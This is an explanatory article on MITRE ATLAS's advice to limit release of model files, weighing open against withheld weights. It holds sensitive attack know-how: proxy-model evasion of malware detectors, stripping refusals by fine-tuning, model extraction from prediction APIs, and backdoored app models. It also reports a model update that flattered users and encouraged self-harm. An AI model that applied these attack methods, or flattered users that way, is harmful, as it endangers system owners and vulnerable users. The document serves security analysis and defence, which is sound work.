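# Withholding AI models and weights as a security measure: the MITRE ATLAS mitigation and the evidence for it

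## What the MITRE ATLAS entry recommends

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on artificial intelligence (AI) systems and of measures against them. The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains it and revises it several times a year. One of the measures is called "Limit Model Artifact Release" (AML.M0001). The July 2026 edition, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), gives the advice in one sentence: organisations should limit the public release of the data, algorithms, model architectures and model checkpoints behind their products.

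The reasoning seems to be that attackers should find it harder to prepare an attack if they have less to study. MITRE cites no study to support this, and many developers instead publish their models for anyone to download. Whether withholding protects anyone depends on which files an organisation keeps back and which threats it is concerned about.

### Artifacts and degrees of release

An AI model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. During training, a program feeds examples to the model and gradually adjusts these values to improve the outputs. The resulting numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters. A small classifier may have a few thousand weights, while a large language model may have hundreds of billions. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has a working copy of the model.

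Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, partly so that a crash doesn't erase their progress. The last checkpoint becomes the product, often after further training, and earlier ones tend to be weaker versions of it. The architecture is the model's design, including the number and type of its layers of computation and how they connect. Someone who has only the architecture still needs data and computing power to train the model. "Model artifact" is the general term for any file that makes up or describes a model, including its training data and configuration files. MITRE notes that adversaries can search public sources for these files by format, such as .pth, which PyTorch uses, or .onnx, which many programs share.

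Release is a matter of degree. The steps below run from least to most open, though real arrangements often mix them.

| Degree of release | What outsiders can do | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing directly | All artifacts |
| Product or online service | Send inputs and see outputs or their effects | All artifacts, plus a view of the queries |
| Structured access | Chosen users test, study or adapt the model under the developer's control | The weights, and the power to end access |
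| Copy on a customer's device | Run the model locally and, with some effort, extract the file | Training data and training code |
| Open-weight download | Run, inspect and alter the model unobserved | Perhaps the data and code |
| Full release | All of the above, and attempt to repeat the training | Nothing of substance |

A developer can also move down this table over time through a staged release, first publishing weaker versions or giving access to small groups, as OpenAI did in 2019 with its language model GPT-2.

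The largest step comes when a copy of the weights leaves the developer's computers. Until then, the developer can monitor how people use the model, block an account or fix a fault for everyone at once. It cannot recall a file that others have downloaded. Security researchers make a similar distinction between black-box access, in which an attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and white-box access, in which the attacker can inspect the model's internals.

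### How the catalogue works

ATLAS grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a 2020 table of attacks on machine learning. MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 with 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 narrower sub-techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). Fourteen of the tactics came from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. By September 2025, ATLAS had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). *MITRE ATLAS*, a third-party capture of the May 2026 edition, reports 101 techniques.

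A tactic is an adversary's goal at one stage of an attack, such as gathering information about the target, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The case studies break real or staged attacks into sequences of techniques, and some describe exercises that researchers ran against deployed products. A mitigation is a defensive measure, and MITRE links each one to the techniques it is meant to counter, with a short reason for each link. In a fact sheet, MITRE defines mitigations as concepts and technologies that "can be used to prevent an attack from being successfully executed", which requires only that a measure could help.

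Since September 2025, MITRE has also graded ATLAS techniques by the evidence behind them. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise against a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. MITRE does not grade mitigations this way, so the "realized" grade of a technique listed with a mitigation is not evidence that the mitigation works.

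MITRE's other recent work on ATLAS has the same emphasis. MITRE (2024) set up an exchange through which trusted contributors share anonymised reports of AI incidents. MITRE (2026) describes tools for rehearsing attacks, beginning with scenarios such as prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a chatbot text that overrides its instructions. Both should improve the evidence on how attacks succeed, but they are not well suited to finding attacks that were abandoned because the attacker lacked a model file, since those leave no incident to report.

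### The entry and its eight links

MITRE created AML.M0001 on 12 April 2023 and last modified it on 31 July 2026. Its category is "Policy", while most other mitigations fall under two technical categories, so the decision belongs to management more than to engineers. MITRE assigns it to the early phase of a project, when an organisation works out its aims and its data, and to deployment. The entry lists no references, and neither does any other mitigation from AML.M0000 to AML.M0019, although some techniques list six or more.

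The wording covers artifacts "used in production, or that are representative of those used in production". This includes a checkpoint from the same training run as a current product, but not an old research model unrelated to any current product. MITRE says to "limit" the release of these artifacts but does not specify how far. The wording also does not distinguish a model that detects spam from one that could help to write malicious software, or a download open to all from access for fifty vetted researchers.

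The connections to techniques contain most of the reasoning. There are eight.

| Linked technique | What the adversary does | MITRE's grade | In the earlier copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Datasets | Collects the target's training data, or similar data | Demonstrated | Yes |
| Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Models | Collects the target's architecture or weights, or similar ones | Demonstrated | Yes |
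| Create Proxy AI Model | Obtains a stand-in for the target model | Demonstrated | No |
| Create Proxy AI Model: Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts | Trains the stand-in from collected data, architectures or models | Demonstrated | No |
| Obtain Capabilities | Acquires software for use in operations | Realized | No |
| Obtain Capabilities: Generative AI | Acquires a model that produces text, images or code for use in operations | Realized | No |
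| Training Data Poisoning | Alters training data to change the resulting model | Realized | Yes |
| AI Artifact Collection | Gathers models and datasets to steal them or to prepare an attack | Realized | No |

The first four form a sequence. An adversary who cannot inspect a company's model looks for public files that resemble it, uses them to obtain a proxy model, and practices attacks on the proxy. MITRE stresses that the adversary can do this work offline, where the owner cannot see it, and says this makes it difficult to mitigate. Withholding the files should make the proxy less accurate and the practice less useful, but MITRE does not estimate how much accuracy the proxy would lose.

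In poisoning, the adversary changes a published artifact instead of studying it. MITRE's only stated reason here is that published datasets can be a target, but elsewhere in the catalogue it describes one way to poison them. Large datasets often circulate as lists of web addresses, and an adversary can buy expired domains on such a list and replace the items they used to host. This harms the dataset's owner only if the owner, or someone whose model the owner relies on, later trains on the altered copy. Keeping a copy of the original data in safe storage would also help against this, so poisoning is a weaker argument for secrecy than the proxy model is.

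MITRE links the mitigation to artifact collection on the grounds that limiting the release of artifacts can reduce an adversary's ability to collect them, which is close to a tautology. This reasoning holds for files on public websites but not for files that an intruder gathers inside a company's network, which the technique also covers.

Two ways of building a proxy are not directly linked to AML.M0001. An adversary can send a model many queries and train a copy on the answers, or take an unrelated off-the-shelf model and hope that it is similar enough. Both remain possible when a company publishes nothing, though secrecy about its architecture may make it harder to choose a good off-the-shelf match.

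### From protecting the owner to preventing misuse

The advice has changed in scope, because the same sentence is now linked to more attack techniques. An earlier copy of MITRE's mitigations, hosted by CIRCL, the computer incident response centre of Luxembourg, has identical wording but links to only three techniques. The copy gives these as codes, which the matching list of MITRE's techniques identifies as public datasets, public models and the poisoning of training data. All three concern the safety of the organisation's own system.

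Five links are therefore newer, but they can be dated only roughly. The earlier copy has an index date of November 2024, but the list of techniques beside it includes some that MITRE created on 12 March 2025, so the three-link version may have lasted into that spring. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS data, had the link to artifact collection by May 2026. The two proxy-model links and the two on obtaining capabilities were present by the July 2026 edition. One of these, the link to the technique for obtaining generative AI, cannot predate 12 March 2025, when MITRE created that technique. MITRE could plausibly have added several of the links in its revision of 31 July 2026, but it does not date individual links.

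CIRCL's copy tags each link "almost-certain", which could be mistaken for a judgement of effectiveness. The tag is better read as a default of the format, since it appears on link after link, whatever the mitigation, and MITRE's own file has no equivalent.

The two links on obtaining capabilities matter most, because they give the advice a second purpose. The reason given for both is that adversaries could take released production models and adapt what they find "as operational capabilities". These adversaries want to use the model against anyone, rather than attack the company that made it. MITRE's description of the technique covers adversaries who run open models on their own machines, or who use versions fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of data) to remove the built-in refusals. The uses it mentions include phishing messages, deepfakes and malicious commands.

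The main sentence of AML.M0001 is poorly suited to preventing misuse. Whether the released file resembles the one in production matters a great deal for an attack on a company's product, but hardly at all for misuse, because a powerful model is just as useful to a criminal if its developer never put it into a product. The sentence also doesn't mention what a model can do, which seems to be the first thing to ask before releasing it. MITRE has widened the measure's purpose by adding links but has not changed the measure itself.

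### The neighbouring mitigations

Several other entries deal with secrecy or access, and the protection they provide is easily credited to AML.M0001. AML.M0000, "Limit Public Release of Information", covers knowledge about a system rather than its files. This includes research papers, the names of researchers and the structure of departments, from which an adversary might infer what techniques a company uses. That entry has also grown, from four links in the earlier copy to fifteen.

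For stored artifacts, AML.M0005 recommends putting access controls on internal model registries and restricting training data to approved users. AML.M0012 adds encryption of sensitive data such as models. Both are for organisations that have already decided to keep the files and now have to stop people from taking them. AML.M0017 advises companies to consider running models in the cloud rather than on customers' devices, where users can get at them. For running models, AML.M0019 recommends that the organisation verify users' identities and monitor their queries for misuse.

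AML.M0001 covers only what an organisation gives away, and other entries cover what others take from it. MITRE does not link AML.M0001 to two of the gravest outcomes, "Full AI Model Access" (white-box knowledge of the architecture and parameters) and the theft of AI intellectual property. It links both to AML.M0005 and AML.M0017, and theft to the encryption entry as well. Publishing a checkpoint also gives everybody full access, but MITRE treats downloading a public model as a separate technique, which it does link to AML.M0001. An organisation that publishes nothing but leaves its storage unprotected has therefore followed AML.M0001 fully.

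### A worked example

Suppose a firm sells a malware detector that uses a trained model to sort harmful files from harmless ones. Its researchers want to publish a paper, the dataset, the architecture and a checkpoint. An adversary writes malware and wants a version that the detector will classify as harmless. MITRE calls this technique "Evade AI Model" and grades it as realized.

The paper comes under AML.M0000. An adversary who searches the technical literature learns what kind of model the firm favours and which features of a file it examines. MITRE advises limiting the connection between published approaches and what runs in production, which is less restrictive than publishing nothing. The firm could publish the method and decline to confirm that its product uses it.

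AML.M0001 begins to apply when the firm releases the dataset. The adversary can then train a proxy on the same examples as the real detector and test new malware against it at leisure. If the firm also accepts contributions to the public dataset and retrains on them, the adversary can submit malicious files labeled "harmless". Releasing the architecture makes building the proxy less of a guess, but the adversary still needs data and computing power. The dataset and architecture are more useful to the adversary together than either is alone, so the firm should assess the two releases together.

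If the checkpoint is the version in production, the adversary needs no proxy. He can compute directly which small changes to a file lower its score. MITRE calls this method white-box optimization and describes it as the most effective. The adversary can also confirm the result on his own computer before the firm sees any queries. An older checkpoint would serve as a very close proxy.

If the firm withholds all four, the adversary can still buy the product, submit files and see the verdicts. MITRE says these black-box attacks are generally less effective and need more queries, which the firm can limit or monitor if they pass through its servers. If the detector runs on customers' laptops, the queries don't pass through those servers, and every customer already has the weights in some form. Not posting the checkpoint online then gives little protection, and AML.M0017's advice on where the model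 runs matters more.

The links about operational capabilities barely apply to this firm, because a criminal has little use for a malware detector except to test malware against it. Those links would matter more than the others for a company whose model writes working attack code.

### Three threats

The techniques and mitigations above involve three threats, and evidence about one of them does not settle the others.

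AML.M0001 was originally meant to address attacks on the owner's deployed system. The firm with the malware detector faces this threat, and successful attacks harm its customers. Withholding is justified only if there is evidence that attackers without the files succeed less often, or need noticeably more resources, than attackers who have them. If attackers can do nearly as well by building a proxy from public material or patiently querying the product, the firm has given up the benefits of openness for little added security.

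Misuse of a model mostly harms people with no connection to its developer. Researchers call the harm a release enables, beyond what existing models and ordinary tools already allow, its marginal risk. Withholding the weights does not end misuse if the developer sells access to the model as a service, but it keeps the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans in place. It reduces misuse only if these work better than the refusals built into a downloaded model, which whoever downloads it can try to remove.

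Theft is more a threat to withholding than a threat that withholding addresses, because nobody needs to steal a file that is free to download. Once an organisation keeps its weights private, the benefit lasts only until an intruder or an employee copies them, or a customer trains a good enough imitation on the model's answers. The relevant evidence is therefore about how long an organisation can keep a valuable file from people who want it, and what that costs.

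## Theory: what an attacker gains when a model is public

Someone who holds a model's weights can do everything a customer of the hosted service can do, and several things the customer cannot. Withholding the weights protects people only to the extent that attackers need those extra abilities. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five differences between open and closed large general-purpose models. More people can get an open model, and they can customise it more freely and run it on their own machines. The developer can neither withdraw it nor monitor how people use it.

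### What possession adds to access

An attacker who has the weights can compute gradients, which show how a slight change to each part of an input would raise or lower a chosen output. Someone with the malware detector's weights can use gradients to alter a file step by step until the verdict changes, while an attacker without them has to infer the same information from many queries. For this reason, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones. Gradients are less convenient for attacking language models, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, but they can still guide a search for wording that makes the model misbehave.

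Gradients mainly help attackers target deployed systems, including those of companies other than the one that published the weights. An input that fools one model can also fool a similar one. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 by first computing them on an open model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones. A company that publishes nothing can therefore still be attacked using models its competitors publish.

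Anyone who has the weights can also run the model as often as their computers allow, and nobody else sees the queries. This helps an attacker practice on a copy of a deployed system, and it lets a criminal misuse a model without risking a ban.

An attacker would fine-tune a model mostly to misuse it, since fine-tuning can remove the model's built-in refusals. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service, but they choose which methods to offer and can monitor what customers do with them. The filters around a service, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers, are even easier to escape than refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls them trivial to disable for anyone who has the model itself.

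The same paper gives an example of why it matters that a developer cannot recall a public file. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, which stops many casual users, but other copies survive. The lack of a recall helps attackers both to misuse the model and to attack deployed systems, since a flaw in a public model also persists in any product whose makers built on it and did not update.

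Attackers can benefit from these powers without having the skill to use them themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. However, they expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the risk from the largest models, because these models need a lot of computing power to run and fine-tune.

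A thief gains these powers by copying the file, but none of them helps him get into a company's network. The public may not know that he has the file.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

A common objection to withholding is that secrecy is a poor basis for security. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Engineers have since applied the idea to security in general and use "security through obscurity" as a criticism.

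The argument was prominent in AI in 2019, after OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) found it in University of Washington researchers' case for publishing Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. The researchers argued that malicious actors could easily build their own model, that defenders need to know about an attack to prepare for it, and that obscurity is ineffective.

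The objection is largely right about deployed systems. If a malware detector fails as soon as somebody obtains its weights, it was never very robust, and attackers can learn a good deal about it from queries or a proxy model. The company should test the detector against people with full access and not rely mainly on secrecy. But AI developers do not yet have anything comparable to the ciphers that meet Kerckhoffs's standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes progress on the worst-case robustness of general-purpose systems as slow. In the meantime, withholding the weights is reasonable if it makes attacks harder.

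Kerckhoffs's principle allows a system to depend on a secret key, which makes a good secret because it is small and easy to replace. Model weights make a poor secret because the file is very large, and a company whose weights leak may have to spend a great deal of money training a model different enough to make the leaked copy useless to attackers.

Kerckhoffs's principle is much less relevant to misuse. It concerns whether an enemy who understands a system can defeat it, but a criminal who writes phishing messages with a language model wants to use the model, not defeat it. Giving him the model is like handing out the contents of a safe, which does not help others check the safe's security the way publishing its design would.

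The MITRE mitigation (AML.M0001) combines these two cases by listing algorithms and architectures alongside checkpoints. An architecture is a design, and keeping it secret is the kind of obscurity Kerckhoffs warned about, whereas a checkpoint contains the capability itself. A developer can follow Kerckhoffs's principle by publishing the full architecture while withholding the checkpoint. Anyone who wanted to misuse the model would still need the data and computing power to train it.

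### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Openness often improves security. Shevlane and Dafoe draw on the legal scholar Peter Swire, who compared open-source software with military defences. Flaws in software are difficult to keep secret, and programmers who learn about them can fix them. An army, by contrast, keeps the location of its land mines secret because it would learn little from outsiders by publishing it.

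Shevlane and Dafoe turn this contrast into a set of questions about any publication. For attackers, they ask:

- Would the attackers have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another?
- Can they understand it and put it to use, and does it contain everything they need?

Publication is therefore most useful to attackers who can apply the knowledge but could not have produced it themselves. The paper calls this range the "Goldilocks zone", and it varies with what a developer releases. A new scientific idea mainly helps highly capable groups, while code helps less capable ones. Weights are especially useful to people who cannot afford to train the model, a group that grows as training gets more expensive.

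For defenders, they ask the same two questions and add three more:

- How many additional people will work on a solution after publication?
- Does an effective solution exist?
- How difficult is it to get everyone to adopt it?

Most of the difference between AI and ordinary software comes from whether solutions exist and how they spread. A vendor can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and the patch fully removes the flaw and installs automatically on many computers. By contrast, when a researcher published a way in 2003 to derive a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building.

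Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often more like the locks, because it exploits social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that would be very hard to change. Automatic detection is only a partial answer, because attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, and a detector for fake voices might have to monitor ordinary people's calls.

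They tentatively conclude that publication in AI would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They consider only the security effects, so a publication that harms security could still be worthwhile for its scientific and economic benefits. The conclusion also depends on the type of misuse. Their main examples are impersonation and fake text, which were prominent worries in 2019. Applying the same questions to a model that finds software flaws favours publication more, because vendors can patch the flaws if they learn of them before attackers do.

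### What auditors lose

Defenders also include people who look for faults in the model itself. In their paper on audits, Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send queries will miss a lot. Gradients help auditors find rare failures that ordinary tests miss. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that the developer's training has suppressed but not removed, and a criminal might recover them the same way.

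Access to a model's internals also allows auditors to draw stronger conclusions. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adapts its answers to please users with different political views. She can find examples by sending queries, but finding none doesn't show that it never happens. With access to the internals, she can test whether a user's stated political views can be detected in the model's internal calculations. If they can't, she has much better evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to them.

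*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the case for more limited access. Black-box access is the minimum an informative audit requires, and it carries fewer risks than deeper access. It also shows how the system behaves in practice, which is what matters to the people it affects. The two positions are compatible, because the minimum for every audit may not be enough for the most dangerous models.

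Auditors can have deep access to a model without its weights being public. Casper and colleagues propose that developers run auditors' tests on their own servers and return the results, an arrangement they call "de facto white-box" access. Of the techniques they compare, copying the parameters is the only one that is possible with full white-box access but not with this arrangement. They also suggest hosting auditors on site, as nuclear facilities do for international inspectors, and binding them by legal duties like those of financial auditors.

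Under these arrangements, some test results might allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights, and how to design an interface that is both flexible and secure is still an open problem. The arrangements also help only the auditors whom a developer or regulator admits, whereas anybody can examine a public model. Still, withholding a model hinders auditing mostly when the developer doesn't offer structured access.

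### Marginal risk

The comparison so far has been between a public model and no public model, but attackers may already have other models, search engines and ordinary hacking tools. Kapoor and colleagues propose measuring the marginal risk of open models in six steps that they adapted from threat modelling in computer security, and they worked through two cases.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
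|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out | Hackers, small groups or states automate the search for flaws | Individuals or online groups alter images of acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk that exists without open models | Attackers already have automated search tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images |
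| 3. Describe the defences that exist without open models | Layered security, early patching, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software has spread widely |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model | People have made vast numbers of images, and fine-tuned models can depict specific individuals |
| 5. Ask how easily defenders could respond | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Suppressing the general models is not feasible, but acting against specially tailored ones is |
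| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools, and better models do not upset the balance | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for software flaws and considerable for the images. Their judgement about software dates from February 2024 and depends on the assumption in the last row, so it may not hold for more capable models.

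The fourth step requires a baseline, and the choice can change the answer. A study might compare an open model with no model at all, with web search, or with the same model offered as a service. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the service is safe, since users can sometimes get around its safeguards too. The comparison with a service matters most to a developer deciding whether to publish the weights of a model it already sells.

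They also applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects such as phishing, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that six were incomplete. This means that none of the six could establish on its own that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong or the risks were small.

The framework's designers acknowledge several limits. It does not weigh risks against benefits, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It does not cover unforeseen dangers. It can also show that several companies need to act together, but it doesn't give them a reason to do so.

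### Small increments that add up

The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) found a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate openness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the serious objection that the total risk may become unacceptable even if each release adds an acceptable amount over what is already available. For example, if each new model raises some risk by 5% compared with the previous one, ten releases raise it by 63%.

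*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. AI companies have been inconsistent about which kind they use. If the baseline includes current models, every release can raise it and make the next model look harmless by comparison. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how total risk could then increase gradually without anyone detecting it.

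Competition makes this worse. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls marginal risk a sensible measure in general, but notes that some companies now allow themselves to weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies also take account of models they merely expect from competitors, each might behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will.

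One reply is to keep the marginal measure but compare every model with the same fixed baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that developers should express the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging an open release against the previous one, calling the practice a slippery slope. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

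Shevlane and Dafoe gave a more demanding answer in 2020. They thought researchers should disregard the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

Defenders of marginal risk can respond that the objection does not show that withholding a particular model would help. If nine similar models are already public, withholding the tenth will prevent very little harm, however high the total risk has risen. Marginal risk is therefore the right measure for predicting what a single release will change. Total risk matters more to a government or group of developers that can set a rule for everyone.

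### A worked model of delay

Withholding a model often only delays attackers, because other developers eventually publish something equivalent. A simple mathematical model can show when the delay is worthwhile. It is only an illustration, and its units are invented.

Suppose a developer withholds a model for L months, until an equal public substitute exists. Each month, withholding prevents an amount of harm d and gives up an amount of benefit g, such as the research and products that public weights would have made possible. The chance that attackers do not obtain the weights anyway, through theft or a leak, is p. Defenders may also use the delay to build protections that remain useful after the substitute appears, and A is the value of that lasting gain.

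If attackers never get the weights, withholding averts Ld of harm and adds A. If they do get them, it achieves neither. It costs Lg in both cases. The expected value of withholding is therefore p(Ld + A) − Lg, which is the same as:

**L(pd − g) + pA**

The table keeps d at 10 and g at 6.

| Months of delay (L) | Chance that attackers lack the weights (p) | Lasting gain from defences (A) | Value of withholding |
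|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | −4 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | −8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 10 | −7 |

When there is no lasting gain, withholding is worthwhile only if pd is greater than g, which here requires p to be above 0.6. Doubling the delay doubles the net benefit or net loss, but doesn't change which of the two it is. A developer who argues that withholding is worthwhile because competitors are far behind therefore also has to show that the weights will stay secure and that the harm averted each month exceeds the benefits lost.

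Lasting defences can make a delay worthwhile even if it would otherwise do more harm than good, as in the fifth row. But if each month of delay still does more harm than good, a long enough delay will cancel that gain, as in the last row. The gain also depends on someone building these defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and describes current efforts to make society more resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested.

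L means different things for different threats. An attacker who wants to misuse a model needs a substitute as capable as the withheld one, so the measured lag of open models is a natural estimate of L. An attacker targeting a company's own product needs a substitute that behaves like that product. A weaker public model may be enough if it makes similar mistakes, and a more capable one may not help.

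In the model, attackers either have the weights from the start or never get them, but withholding the weights would still give two months of benefit if they were stolen in the third month. The model also treats all attackers alike, although a government that steals the weights may keep them from ordinary criminals. A should depend on L, since defenders need time, and A could be negative if outside researchers would have found important flaws in a public AI model. The model also leaves out how one company's decision affects what others release.

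Its most important omission may be that a developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot take back a published one. Waiting therefore has extra value when the developer is uncertain about d and expects to learn more about it soon. Averages also hide the difference between frequent small harms and a small chance of a catastrophe, which many people would give up more to avoid.

Theory does not determine how large these quantities are. The formula holds whether the monthly harm averted is close to zero, as it might be for a malware detector, or enormous, as it might be for a model that helps to make a biological weapon.

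## Experiments: attacking deployed systems without their model files

Researchers can test whether withholding model files protects a company's deployed product by attacking such products with varying amounts of knowledge. They have repeatedly shown that attackers can succeed without the files, though often less reliably. Few have measured how much more the same attackers would achieve with the files.

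### How a proxy attack works

In a proxy attack, the attacker finds an input that fools the proxy and then tries it on the target. This often works because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If two companies train spam filters on similar mail, both filters may treat a word such as "meeting" as a sign of legitimate email. A spammer who discovers this on one filter has a fair chance of using the word to get past the other.

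The proxy can even be a model that the attacker cannot inspect. According to OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a guide from a software security non-profit, a rival's closed service can be useful if it has looser query limits than the target.

OWASP also gives rules of thumb for how many queries an attack needs. An attacker who knows nothing about the model typically sends thousands, and one who knows it fully needs about a tenth as many. An attacker with a proxy may need none. Owners often rely on limiting queries. At one query a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 of them takes about seven days, which gives the owner time to notice, but a proxy can remove that delay.

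According to OWASP, attacks are more likely to transfer when the proxy resembles the target in structure and complexity, which supports withholding the model. But attacks that researchers prepare on simpler proxies also tend to transfer well, so attackers may still find an adequate proxy without the model files.

### Exercises against commercial products

MITRE's case studies include six exercises that show what attackers can do when the owner has not published the model.

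| Target and year | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks' detector of malware traffic, 2020 (CS0000) | A published paper on a similar detector and about 60 million records of web traffic | The detector rated altered malware traffic as benign with over 80% confidence |
| Cylance's antivirus software, 2019 (CS0003) | The product, public talks and patents | A single string, added to malicious files, got them past the detector |
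| Google Translate, Bing Translator and Systran, 2020 (CS0005) | The public services, and papers describing their data and architectures | Prepared inputs caused wrong words, vulgar output and missing sentences on Google's and Systran's websites |
| Proofpoint's email filter, 2019 (CS0008) | Scores that the filter left in email headers | Malicious emails received good scores |
| Kaspersky's malware detector, 2021 (CS0014) | The product, including the part that runs on customers' computers | Most of the altered malware files escaped detection |
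| Android apps, 2021 (CS0013) | The apps, with the models inside them | 54 apps were vulnerable to tampering |

The Palo Alto exercise is closest to the sequence MITRE has in mind. The team trained a proxy model that caught about 99% of malicious traffic, with a false alarm rate of about 0.01%. It then removed parts of the traffic that malware does not usually need, and adjusted the result until the detector missed it. However, the team worked for the product's maker and chose training data similar to the company's own. An outsider might struggle to collect 60 million suitable records. MITRE's account also leaves some doubt about whether the final test ran against the product itself or only against the proxy model.

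Researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber defeated Cylance without a proxy. They switched on detailed logging, which showed how the software scored each file, and found a second model that could override the first. They triggered the override by combining malware with features of trusted files. The team that attacked Proofpoint sent many emails through the company's filter, trained a copy on the scores that came back, and used the copy to learn which words helped an email pass. Both companies had kept their models private, but their products revealed much about how the models scored inputs.

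The Berkeley researchers had less information, since a translation service returns only a translation. They used published papers to choose similar data and architectures, then trained replicas on the services' answers. *Towards Secure MLOps*, a 2025 survey that follows the ATLAS framework, describes this kind of reading as a usual first step. It mentions papers, preprints and especially technical blogs, which tend to give more practical detail. These sources come under AML.M0000, the mitigation on publishing information, and a company could withhold every model file without affecting them.

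Kaspersky's researchers tested a case between black-box and white-box access. The company's detector ran on its servers, but a program on each customer's computer first extracted the features the detector would examine, such as details of a file's header and the text inside it. The researchers learned which features mattered by studying this program, then trained a proxy on the product's verdicts and used it to prepare files that the real detector missed. Moving a model to the cloud keeps its weights private, but the software left on customers' computers may give an attacker enough information to evade it.

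The phone apps differ because their developers had given every user a copy of the model. Researchers from Microsoft Research and elsewhere took models out of apps in the Google Play store and inserted a hidden component that changed the model's output when a chosen object appeared in the camera's view. The vulnerable apps included ones for cash recognition, parental control and face authentication. To harm anyone, an attacker would still have to get the altered app onto the victim's phone.

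None of the attackers in the six exercises relied on a checkpoint that the owner had deliberately published for download. Two other cases are closer to what AML.M0001 is supposed to prevent. In 2020 a Microsoft team used a publicly available base model to attack a new company product. Another Microsoft team copied a model and its training data from inside the company's network, prepared inputs offline, and used them successfully on the live service. But neither team repeated its attack without the model file, so MITRE's records do not show how much the file helped.

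These exercises mostly involve detectors and other predictive models from 2019 to 2021, and their results may not carry over to today's language models. They are also weak evidence of how often such attacks fail, because a team that gave up would have had little reason to report it.

### Recovering a model from its answers

An attacker can sometimes even calculate the withheld weights. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues did this with small models on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016).

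Their simplest target was logistic regression, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds a constant and turns the total into a probability. If **x** is the list of inputs, **w** the list of weights, β the constant and p the probability, then:

**ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β**

The attacker chooses **x** and the service returns p, so each query gives one equation in the unknown weights. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 random queries are almost always enough to solve for them. For a model with two inputs, that means three queries.

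Tramèr and colleagues copied a model on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. They needed a different method for decision trees, and used it to copy one on BigML with 4,013 queries in about 35 minutes. The copies agreed with the originals on every input the researchers tested. The researchers attacked real services, but they had trained the target models themselves as stand-ins for other people's.

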